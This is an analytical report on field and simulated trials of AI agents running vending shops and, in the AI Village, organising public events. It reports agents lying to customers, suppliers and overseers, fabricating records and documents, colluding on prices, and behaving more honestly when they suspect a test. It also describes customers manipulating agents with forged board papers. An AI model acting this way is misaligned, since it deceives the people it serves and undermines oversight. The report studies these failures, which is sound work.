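The operators made bolder claims in 2026. Petersson told Fortune in June that the Anthropic machine was doing so well after six months that "it started to become a bit boring". After a year, he said, he didn't think humans could do much better. According to Lichtenberg's report of the conversation, he also estimated that AI could already replace people in a vending-machine business, and could do so in two years at a company like Walmart and in five in health care.

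Some of the evidence supports him. Six months after the start would be the autumn of 2025, when the weekly profits became steady. The machine was still running at Anthropic's headquarters in spring 2026, and OpenAI and xAI also had machines in their offices, according to *What happens when AI runs a store*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Sources. The laboratories' willingness to keep the machines suggests that people like them, but doesn't show that the machines make money. Andon Labs calls the Anthropic machine "a huge hit" when recruiting staff through Y Combinator, but it has an obvious interest in saying so to applicants.

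The claim about humans is harder to accept. Lichtenberg reports no revenue or costs to support it, and no trial in which a person ran the same shop. Petersson had said on Latent Space that spring that models were still far worse than a person would be at the simulated Vending-Bench, where the human figure is Andon Labs' own estimate of what a decent manager would earn. Both statements can be true, because a few shelves in an office can earn only so much. A competent agent may come close to that limit and still fall far short in a business with more room to grow.

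Fortune also tried out an agent from Andon Labs before the conference where Petersson spoke. About 25 editors and reporters asked this agent, Vendo, to obtain supplies for the attendees. It turned down requests for firearms and marijuana, but it could not keep up with so many orders at once. Vendo lost track of several, recorded that it had obtained items when it had not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived barely in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent was very good with a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. The parallel branches at Anthropic were supposed to solve this problem. Vendo's false records are also a form of fabrication, which could cause a real shop to lose stock and customers.

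A test from the end of the year gives some idea of how much the office setting helps. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents had to think up and run their own online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money, about $2,740 in total, and together they made 12 sales. Many sound businesses would also show a loss after 77 hours, so little can be concluded about how these would have ended up. But the models were much newer than the ones used in the profitable weeks of 2025, and they had to find their own customers, whereas Claudius had a building full of people who already knew about the shop and could order from it over Slack.

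## Vending machines among customers who tried to trick them

Andon Labs also put vending machines in other offices, where customers usually tried to trick each agent several times a day. By August 2025 it had seven machines in all, at AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report* (2025) lists six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales up to then, or about $2,000 per machine. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly helped them.

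The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but Andon Labs found them poor at planning and judgement. They could run short of money even when no customer tricked them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview from the same summer, Petersson described an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with roughly $1,600 in its account. When the payment failed, it bought three and had about $100 left.

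### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.0, announced a Happy Hour when everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark wanted nothing in stock and asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

A second customer, Ben, said he would buy a thousand of those credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, an ordinary prepayment. Ben asked it to recalculate, and it agreed that he should get 1,000 credits worth $50 each for $1 each, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit itself, so he had $49,000 of credit and had paid nothing. After $13 of other orders, $48,987 remained.

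Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, more than three times the total sales of all seven machines. That figure could be too high, because credit costs a shop nothing until somebody spends it, and then only what the shop paid for the goods. It could also be far too low, because at Happy Hour prices each remaining dollar of credit would buy anything. The agent had just told another customer that a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, was on the menu for $1.

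After someone asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense, the agent worked out that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Its message still listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash.

Ben was misleading the agent, but the customer who wanted the truck only asked a question, and the agent set the price itself. The agent also adopted a goal from a customer, who asked it to begin every message with a trust score and a business score for the person it was talking to. Ben scored 10 out of 10 on both. Andon Labs thought the agent was working much harder on those scores than on its profits.

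Other requests led agents away from vending. A customer who pretended to have $1 million asked for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a person reviewing it stopped it from being sent. Another agent created a board of directors for itself and made a trusted customer the chairman.

### A shopping-cart tool and a pricing team that did not exist

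The agents also deceived people. Backlund once asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. It replied that a script logged in to the company's account, filled the cart and stopped before placing the order so that a person could approve it. It had no such script, but when Backlund asked for details, it gave him a technical name for the tool, five inputs and a list of the data the tool supposedly returned. When he warned that he might replace its model or shut it down, the agent offered to stop filling carts in advance but never admitted that it couldn't fill them.

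In another conversation, Petersson asked who made sure that prices were fair to everyone. The agent, which ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, described a four-person pricing and finance team. Petersson asked for their names. In written reasoning that Andon Labs published, the agent noted that it had no names to give and should avoid inventing "real" ones, then chose four generic names. It presented these to Petersson as the names of the staff. Another agent on the same model invented a safety inspection report, with a date, findings and a link, and said it had emailed a copy.

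Whether these statements were lies depends on what the model had represented internally when it made them. The evidence for this is clearer for gpt-oss-20b, which wrote that it lacked the information before making it up, than for GPT-5, whose shopping-cart story is not accompanied by any reasoning. Andon Labs says that many false statements have more mundane causes, such as an agent forgetting to look up an order before reporting on it.

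The company found that nearly all the deception consisted of inventing something to please a customer. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that said it had placed an order when it hadn't. When asked for the confirmation, it wrote itself an email that looked like one and forwarded it to the staff. An agent also mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When people suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, it said that they had only chatted briefly and that it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. The company's explanation fits the first false statement in each case better than the later ones, since an agent acting only to please people would have sent the invitation. The agents seem to have been keeping an earlier story consistent, much as Claudius did when it claimed to have visited Andon Labs in person.

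### Three weeks in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In late 2025 Anthropic lent a vending machine to the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, the paper's technology columnist, led the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). Anthropic says the reporters tested both the original set-up from spring 2025 and the later one with more tools and a manager.

Wilkins gives the fullest summary of the Journal's results in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval. The trial ran for three weeks, though Wilkins doesn't say how long each arrangement lasted.

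Claudius at first told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged some 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours in which everything in the machine was free. Another colleague convinced it that charging for goods broke the Journal's rules, so it kept prices at zero. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that this took only days.

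Claudius later bought bottles of wine, a live fish and the PlayStation, and gave them away. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so somebody presumably approved that order. If so, the people running the trial allowed some of the losses, which is reasonable in a test but unlikely in a business.

Seymour Cash, the manager agent, stopped the giveaway and said it would wait for sales to come in. Long returned with forged documents in which the company's board suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit vending. Cash argued briefly and gave in, and Claudius made everything free again.

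Wilkins reports that Claudius finished about $1,000 in debt, while PYMNTS says the business was more than $1,000 in the red. These figures could mean a total loss of about $1,000, or about $2,000 if Claudius owed the money after using up its starting balance. Either way, it lost at least four times as much in three weeks as it had in five weeks at Anthropic.

### Why the agents believed their customers

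Anthropic's published instructions for Claudius are ordinary English sentences, such as an instruction to be concise. The scaffold combines sentences like these with customers' messages, search results and the agent's notes, and the model reads everything as text. Labels show which parts come from the developer and which from a customer, and developers train models to give developer instructions more weight. But this is a learned tendency, and customers can sometimes persuade a model to act against it.

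In the newsroom, one model both read the chat and set the prices, so a customer who convinced it had in effect changed the shop's rules. An ordinary online shop keeps its prices in a database that only staff accounts can change, so nothing a customer types into the chat window affects them.

The agents also had few ways to check what people told them. In one office, the Slack connection identified users only by name. Customers copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Even if the agent had been suspicious, it could not have told the two accounts apart. The shop lost nothing, because a person still had to make the final purchase. Long's board papers were similarly hard to check. A human manager would have phoned a director, but an agent can't do that if it doesn't know who the directors are.

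Even without contacting Apple, the agent could have doubted that the company's entire workforce had voted on the name of a vending-machine manager, so missing information can't explain every mistake. Petersson said on The Cognitive Revolution that a model asked directly whether something is illegal will answer correctly, but may not notice the problem when someone is tricking it into doing that thing.

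Agents seem easier to trick in long conversations. According to Backlund, they usually resisted tricks of one or two messages, such as a story about a kidnapped grandmother, although one customer got a free bag of crisps by claiming to have lost his food stamps. But Backlund thought the agents had believed every story that a customer built up over ten or more messages. The agent loop probably explains this. After 140 messages, much of the text the model reads is the customer's argument and the agent's replies, including everything it has already conceded, while the instruction to make a profit takes up only a sentence or two.

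If this account is right, stronger instructions will help only up to a point, and fixed limits in the software would be more dependable. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have ended the free-for-all no matter what customers told Claudius, but it would also have blocked sensible discounts on food about to expire. Anthropic describes this as a general difficulty, because guardrails have to cover unforeseen situations without making the agent too restricted to be useful.

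### Whether it was a fair test

On The Cognitive Revolution, Andon Labs founders Petersson and Backlund disagreed about how realistic the vending machines in AI companies were. Petersson thought they were probably less realistic than Andon Labs' own simulation, because researchers treated them as mascots to play with. Backlund replied that people will try to mess with any agent they can chat to. Petersson agreed, but said the simulation would be the better guide if nobody knew a model was running the machine.

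Some evidence from outside the laboratories supports Backlund's view. An employee at the company's San Francisco store told Sources that customers most consistently asked the agent for discounts, which is much milder than forging board papers. In a real business, forging documents to get free goods could lead to dismissal or prosecution. The reporters faced no such risk, and a spectacular failure made a better story than a month of ordinary sales. They also shared a Slack channel, so one person's success could benefit everybody.

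Customers' behaviour affected the results. At Anthropic, where the staff had grown tired of pressing for bargains, Claudius had few loss-making weeks by late 2025. In the newsroom, where it ran partly with the same kind of set-up, reporters ruined it within three weeks. The comparison is rough because the sites also differed in size and in how long they had been running, but Wilkins goes too far in concluding from the newsroom that an AI able to make people money remains a fantasy.

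Hostile customers can matter even when they are rare. If a shop earns $1 from each honest customer and loses $1,000 to each successful trick, one successful trickster among a thousand customers wipes out the profit. An operator would need to know how often people try to trick the machine and how often they succeed, but neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published those rates.

The operators defend the trials as a way of finding faults. Anthropic valued the newsroom as a hostile setting that it did not control. Andon Labs accepts that its choice of offices makes the trials somewhat less realistic, and says it may move to calmer ones if models begin to detect how unusual their situation is. Both positions are sensible, but they make the losses weak evidence of what an ordinary shop would earn.

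Wilkins reports that Logan Graham of Anthropic also called the newsroom trial "enormous progress" and said he expected a model like Claudius to make people a lot of money one day. The accounts don't support the claim of progress very well. The loss was larger than in the spring, and although the reporters tested both the old and new set-ups, neither Anthropic nor Wilkins gives separate results for each.

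Petersson said that Grok, the model in the vending machine at xAI's office, was harder to trick than Claude, but this was his impression and not based on a count. He also thought that customers adapted to the model. At xAI they may have tried more sophisticated tricks, while Anthropic's staff treated the more emotional Claude as a pet. Counting the successful tricks at each office would therefore measure differences between the customers as well as the models.

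Fortune's journalists repeated the exercise in 2026 with the agent Vendo. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and said a request was officially approved. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo rejected it. Petersson's relieved comment was about illegal goods, so Vendo may have rejected the request because of the goods rather than because it detected the forgery. A forged letter asking for legal goods, such as free crisps, would have been a better test of whether agents had become harder to deceive.

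## The simulated vending business and how it differs from a real one

Vending-Bench, the February 2025 simulation that led to the office shops, uses ordinary software and other language models in place of the customers, the wholesalers and the worker who fills the machine. Researchers can run the same business many times and give every model the same conditions, which they can't do with a real shop.

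### $500 and a daily fee of $2

The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for the machine. It goes bankrupt if it can't pay the fee ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson gave it tools for desk work, such as searching the web, writing email and checking the bank balance. To fill the machine, collect the cash or change a price, it has to instruct a second language model, which stands in for a human worker at no charge. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The model can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what sold and receives new email.

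The model finds real wholesalers on the web and writes to them, but the replies are simulated. If the address exists, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes a reply based on web search results about the company. Goods reach the storeroom a few days after an order.

The simulation calculates each product's total daily sales rather than modelling individual customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a usual number of sales, a reference price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. For example, a drink might usually sell 10 cans a day at a reference price of $2.00, with an elasticity of 1.5. Raising the price to $2.50, a 25% increase, would reduce sales by 1.5 × 25% = 37.5%, to 6.25 cans. If each can costs the shop $1.00, daily profit would fall from $10.00 to about $9.40. The software then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds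 random noise. A model can find a good price by trying several over time.

The score is the model's net worth at the end, which counts its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played for five hours through a chat interface and finished with $844.

### A wide spread and a letter to the FBI

Each model played five times, and two of them beat the person on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. The totals make o3-mini look better than it was, because its runs lasted longer than the person's, which covered only 67 simulated days. The person gained about $5 a day, while the paper's averages imply a little under $4 a day for o3-mini.

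The results varied greatly from run to run. Sonnet made money in three of its five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing. Failures often began with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on that morning the model told the worker to stock the goods. Sometimes the goods did not arrive until later that day, so the worker reported an error. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon, but the models looked for a larger problem.

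In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant failure. It looked for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee. Because Sonnet considered the business closed, it treated the charge as theft and wrote to the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It replied to the scaffold's standing message instructing it to continue its mission by saying that the business was dead and the matter was now one for law enforcement. It never resumed work in the nearly 700 messages that remained. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to buy stock and start again.

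Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a wholesaler of keeping $272.50 without delivering the goods, although they had arrived. The model wrote to the wholesaler every day and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether full context windows caused these breakdowns. They found almost no relationship between the day a model's window filled and the day its sales stopped (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. Forgetting therefore can't be the main cause. The models more often went wrong by adopting a false belief about a delivery and basing later decisions on it.

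### A harder version and a competition

Later in 2025 Andon Labs replaced the simulation with a version that draws on its experience with real machines. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The model has better tools for notes and reminders. A run covers a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, up from a maximum of 2,000. The score is the bank balance at the end, which excludes the value of unsold stock.

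In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score. Other researchers have since built simulated online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, adds several sites and measures how an agent's performance changes with the size of the business.

Scores on Vending-Bench 2 roughly doubled during 2026. Futurism reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000. The autumn figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

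| Model | Average balance after a simulated year | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 新智元, 15 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Andon Labs, 24 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs, 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Andon Labs, 24 September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs, 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 新智元, 15 November 2026 |
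| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs, 24 September 2026 |

Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, so even the best model makes about a quarter of that. The research group Epoch AI also lists scores on its *Vending-Bench 2* page, but they come from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

The score leaves out the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the business paid those fees, Astra's lead over Sol would shrink from about $1,090 to about $380, well within the margin of $1,074 that Andon Labs lists for Astra's average.

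### Lies to suppliers and a price agreement

As the models got better at making money, many also behaved worse. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had already refused. The new supplier matched the invented quote. In another run, it understated each price it had paid by about a fifth and claimed that a previous distributor had charged the lower prices "for months", although it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate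 shipments. Both Grok and Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers.

In the Arena, agents could also try to fix prices. In a contest in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. Reece took this as a reason not to make an AI the chief executive yet. In the United States, such an agreement between real companies would be illegal even if nobody kept to it.

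Opus 5 proposed or joined such cartels in all six of its Arena games. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, reports that the model also lied to suppliers and betrayed rival agents. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times but always decided against it, so a developer can apparently reduce one kind of misconduct while others remain.

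The autumn results weaken the argument in *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* that high earnings and misconduct have gone together, with Claude models leading in both. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet it earned about $4,300 more than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lied and earned less than either GPT-6 model. Lying sometimes got a model a better price, but bargaining well and finding cheaper suppliers probably mattered more.

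The instructions may encourage this conduct, since they tell the model it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". A person with the same instructions would still be expected to obey the law, but would also know that a real wholesaler could sue or stop answering. A simulated wholesaler can do much less harm to a dishonest buyer.

### Tungsten, rotten potatoes and other things missing from the formula

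Andon Labs' real machines exposed its agents to problems that the simulation leaves out.

| | Simulated business | Real shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | A formula produces daily sales, and in the second version some customers demand refunds | People haggle, joke, lie and ask for tungsten cubes |
| Goods | Stock stays saleable | Food rots and people steal |
| Physical work | A second model does it for free | Workers need pay, time and clear instructions |
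| Finding customers | Buyers come to the machine | A new business may have none |
| Bill for the model | Outside the score | The operator has to pay it |

The first office shop was an early test of how well results from the simulation carry over to a real business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gained about $1,700 on average in the simulation, but Claudius, running on a newer Sonnet model, lost money at Anthropic. The simulated customers could not ask for discounts, so the simulation could not show that the model would give one to almost anybody. It also did not penalise a model for buying too much food, a mistake that was later costly at the Stockholm café.

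Another failure did appear in the simulation first. Before Sonnet wrote to the FBI and Claudius emailed Anthropic's security staff, each agent had come to believe something false about its own situation and had rejected or ignored the evidence against it. A long simulated run is a cheap way to find out whether a model tends to do this.

A high score in the simulation is good evidence that an agent can keep working for thousands of messages, reorder on time and negotiate with suppliers. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the models of early 2025 did less and less as the days went by. A shop can't run without that steady activity. But a high score is little evidence that the agent can resist a customer with forged documents or notice that nobody wants what it sells.

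Rankings on Vending-Bench 2 were also no useful guide to how models did in a short trial with real online businesses. In that trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to find their own customers. Fable 5.2, which ranked 12th on Vending-Bench 2, made 11 of the 12 sales. A Gemini 4 model made the other sale and lost the most money, about $1,280, though it was a different version from the one that leads the simulation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work.

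新智元, drawing on Andon Labs' posts, reports that Fable 5.2, which ranked low, recognised the simulation and remembered from the original paper that each product had an elasticity and a reference price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed small orders and paid 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result. In a real shop, where a supplier's bankruptcy would be real, the model might order more boldly or be just as suspicious.

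Recognising a test can also change how honestly a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one sentence to a different task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. The experiment was quick and used a single task, but it suggests that a model that behaves honestly in the simulation may not do so in a real shop. The simulation could also make a model look less honest than it would be in a real shop, because a model that thinks it is playing a game may lie more readily to an imaginary wholesaler than to a real one.

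## Two public events organised by the AI Village agents

The agents of the AI Village have held two public events, both in San Francisco. Unlike in Vending-Bench, where the software supplies the buyers, the agents had to find their own guests. In June 2025, 23 people came to a park to hear a story that the agents had written. In June 2026, more than 70 people signed up for an evening of demonstrations that much newer models had prepared, and 15 came.

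The evidence for the first event, in 2025, is much better than for the second, in 2026. AI Digest publishes a day-by-day summary of each goal, but Claude models write these summaries, and each carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. Readers can check the 2025 summary against a recap by AI Digest's staff, an interview with its founder, Adam Binksmith, and an essay by the event's host. For the 2026 event, the summary is almost the only source. The project's blog, AI Village, had no staff-written recap of it by early July.

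### A story and 100 guests

The agents partly chose the first goal themselves. In May 2025 they had just finished raising money for charity and wanted to write an interactive story. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the staff hinted that this was a modest aim for a team of leading models, so the agents combined it with an idea from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. Binksmith had passed on that idea, which was his favourite, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*, a summary of the days before the goal began. On 15 May he posted the wording: "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person".

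Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were the first four agents. About a week later AI Digest replaced GPT-4.1 with o4-mini, and soon afterwards replaced o4-mini with Claude Opus 4. Before it was replaced, o4-mini told the other agents that the draft story was about 4,500 words long, apparently without having opened it, and Binksmith told it that it was "making a bunch of stuff up".

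Each agent had its own computer and a Google account, but had no money and could not make phone calls. Any visitor to the website could join the agents' group chat, and visitors gave advice, solved problems and played tricks. AI Digest later wrote that this generation of agents "needed hand-holding to get anywhere".

The agents worked for two hours each weekday. On The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith put the whole project at about 30 days, or roughly 60 hours, while the day-by-day summary gives 33 days and 48 hours. The summary's figures match the calendar, since 18 June is 33 days after 16 May and the period includes 24 weekdays, which makes 48 hours at two hours each. Binksmith seems to have included the weekends.

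Writing the story took almost none of this time. GPT-4.1 wrote all of "Resonance" in the first few hours, and Sonnet moved it into a slide deck. It is a science-fiction story in which the audience votes on what happens next. Gemini made illustrations with an image generator but couldn't work out how to share them. It tried pasting one into the chat as a long string of code, which the chat cut off, and then emailed one to the other agents, who ignored it. The finished slides had much cruder drawings, and the staff found Gemini's illustrations on its computer after the event.

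### Eight emails about a venue

o3 took charge of finding a venue. It had already proposed to pay with "the shared Agent Village credit card", and Binksmith had told it that no such card existed. The agents still planned around an imaginary budget, which he remembered as $2,000. They ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets, checking wheelchair access and audio equipment.

They rarely wrote to any of these places. In 26 days o3 sent one email to a venue, Sonnet three and Opus four. Sonnet began negotiating with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500. (Binksmith recalled that no real venue had replied, but the recap is more specific.)

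The agents then tried free places, including a library in Oakland. When the library didn't answer, Opus decided that somebody should phone but recognised that it couldn't. Sonnet asked the staff to call, but o3 insisted that it could handle the calls itself. A visitor offered to phone for them, then noticed that the library took bookings online. According to AI Digest's day-by-day summary, the room closed at 5.30 p.m. on Saturdays, but the agents wanted it for 7 p.m.

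Another visitor suggested that venues might mistake emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" for spam, so the agents gave themselves human names. o3 became Olivia Zhao. Using human names was a sensible way to get more replies, but it would also have kept venue staff from knowing they were dealing with a program.

Binksmith ended the venue search by suggesting a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park almost at once. Binksmith estimated that the agents had spent around 14 days on the search. The recap places his suggestion around the 20th day of the project, but the day-by-day summary places it on 10 June, the 26th day, eight days before the event. The agents could have picked a park at any time, but they had kept looking for a room without asking whether they needed one. According to the day-by-day summary, Binksmith also told them not to bother with a permit.

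### The mailing list of 93 people

Once the place was settled, Sonnet created a sign-up form and started promoting the event on Twitter. Then o3 told Sonnet to look up a mailing list of 93 people, which o3 had made up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". This probably made matters worse, because an empty export looks like a real list that has lost its contents.

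All four agents tried to recover the list. Several visitors told them that it had never existed, but they kept searching for four days, by the staff's count. Opus tried to rebuild it from the addresses in its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the Village's help desk. Sonnet's version added three venue contacts, and o3's eventually included local media outlets.

On 13 June Binksmith told the agents that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". The list appears in the day-by-day summary ten days before this message, so some agents may have believed it existed for longer than the four days they spent searching.

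His explanation fits the way the agents kept notes. Each could add a line to its memory after every chat message or computer session, so a single false sentence from o3 could end up in four sets of notes. Each agent then saw the list in its own notes and in the others' messages, which looked like confirmation even though it all came from o3. In the vending trials, agents mostly told their made-up claims to customers and staff, who could object, while the other agents in the Village seldom objected.

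AI Digest's staff concluded that o3 made up far more than the other agents, which tended to take things at face value. They suspected that the venue search would have gone much better with a Claude model in charge. That seems plausible, since Opus at least knew that it couldn't use a phone. But both Claude agents joined the search for the list, and nobody repeated the project with a different leader.

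Meanwhile, the agents were overlooking real guests. According to the day-by-day summary, several versions of the sign-up form didn't work for the public, and o3 shared incomplete links that led to an error page. Visitors eventually taught the agents to copy and paste links instead of typing them from memory. Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody had confirmed, until Opus opened the form's responses and found eight sign-ups.

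### What reached the host, and when

The staff had arranged for someone to stream the event but left the agents to find a host. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed, but Sonnet had already found a volunteer on Twitter. She was Larissa Schiavo, who worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of the event, Schiavo says she offered mainly out of curiosity.

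She saw the tweet on 17 June, the day before the event. (The day-by-day summary gives 16 June as the date she volunteered, but she reproduces the dates of her emails.) Sonnet replied to her offer within 15 minutes. It told her where to stand in the park, asked her to arrive by 6.30 p.m. for a 7 p.m. start, and said to expect 20 to 25 people. She would read the story aloud, take three votes and lead a short discussion. Sonnet also promised step-by-step instructions, which never arrived.

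When Schiavo hadn't answered after 17 minutes, the agents listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered sending an urgent reminder. She then wrote three times between 1.25 and 2.36 that afternoon, asking for the guide and more information. Nobody replied because the agents had gone offline for the day. Schiavo didn't know that they ran only during set hours.

The agents came back online at 6 p.m. on the day of the event. At 6.08 Schiavo received the slides, two posters and a QR code that didn't work. She had 22 minutes to get to the park and less than an hour before she was supposed to read a story she had never seen. She had already decided to go without confirmation. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet terminal, because phone reception in Dolores Park is poor, and used her earphones as a microphone for the stream.

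The agents found a host, Schiavo, with a single tweet the day before the event, but then left her without an answer for more than a day. Schiavo writes that she takes her word very seriously, and a less conscientious volunteer might well have given up.

### The evening in Dolores Park

Schiavo started reading at 7.05 p.m., after checking with the agents that she could begin five minutes late. After the first vote, she found that the next part of the story made no sense. She reported the problem in the Village chat, and the agents edited the slides while the audience waited. The staff credit Opus with the correction, while Schiavo remembered Sonnet as the most helpful. The story had other dead ends. One guest thought the agents would have made fewer such errors in plain text than in a slide deck.

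o3 was less helpful. It told Schiavo that it could phone her, and that it could go to the park and read the story itself. At one point it also insisted that it had a mobile phone and that its name was Olivia Zhao, the pseudonym from the venue search.

Afterwards the agents decided to thank Schiavo with food, and she asked for cheese pizza. They went from one delivery website to another but had no credit card. While they were trying to order, a man from a running group nearby walked over and offered the guests some leftover cheese pizzas. This alarmed several people, but the agents had not arranged it.

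The best figure for attendance is 23, which both the staff recap and Binksmith give. Schiavo's estimates of "20-odd" and "25 or so" are consistent with it, and the "approximately 25" in the day-by-day summary is probably 23 rounded up. Fewer than a quarter of the intended 100 guests came, though the forecast Sonnet gave Schiavo the day before was right.

Schiavo writes that the guests were mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. One person had flown in from Texas. Nobody recorded how many came because of the agents' promotion and how many would have come to support a friend, so the turnout of 23 can't be credited entirely to Sonnet's tweets.

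Binksmith observed that the people in the park mostly saw the parts that worked. They heard a story, voted and went home, much as they would at any other small event. The agents wrote the story, publicised the date, collected sign-ups and recruited the host. But a person had to tell them to use a park, others had to tell them that their mailing list did not exist, and Schiavo had to save the event when the agents went silent.

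The agents soon planned a second gathering with cake for 29 June, and Schiavo offered to spend up to $100 on supplies. This time they tried to get a permit for the park. They couldn't log in to the city's booking system, and their help desk took more than a day to respond, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*, the summary of the week after the event. The staff recap mentions an "encore picnic" but gives no attendance figure.

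### A rented venue in June 2026

On Monday 8 June 2026, AI Digest (2026) gave the goal "Organize an event!" to the strongest model in the Village from each of four developers: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5 joined them on Tuesday, and the group held an event that Saturday. Eleven other agents spent the week in a separate chat room with instructions to surprise one another.

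AI Digest had changed the rules since 2025. Visitors could no longer write in the group chat, because the staff wanted to see what the agents would do by themselves. Agents also needed approval to contact anyone who hadn't written to them first, and the staff approved a message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. The agents were working at least four hours a day by then, so they had 20 hours or more to prepare.

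The agents also had Schiavo's help from the first day, which AI Digest had arranged. She offered them two venues: The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and Vivarium, which holds about 300. They chose The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. By mid-afternoon on Monday they had a date and a paid-for venue, which the first team hadn't managed in 26 days.

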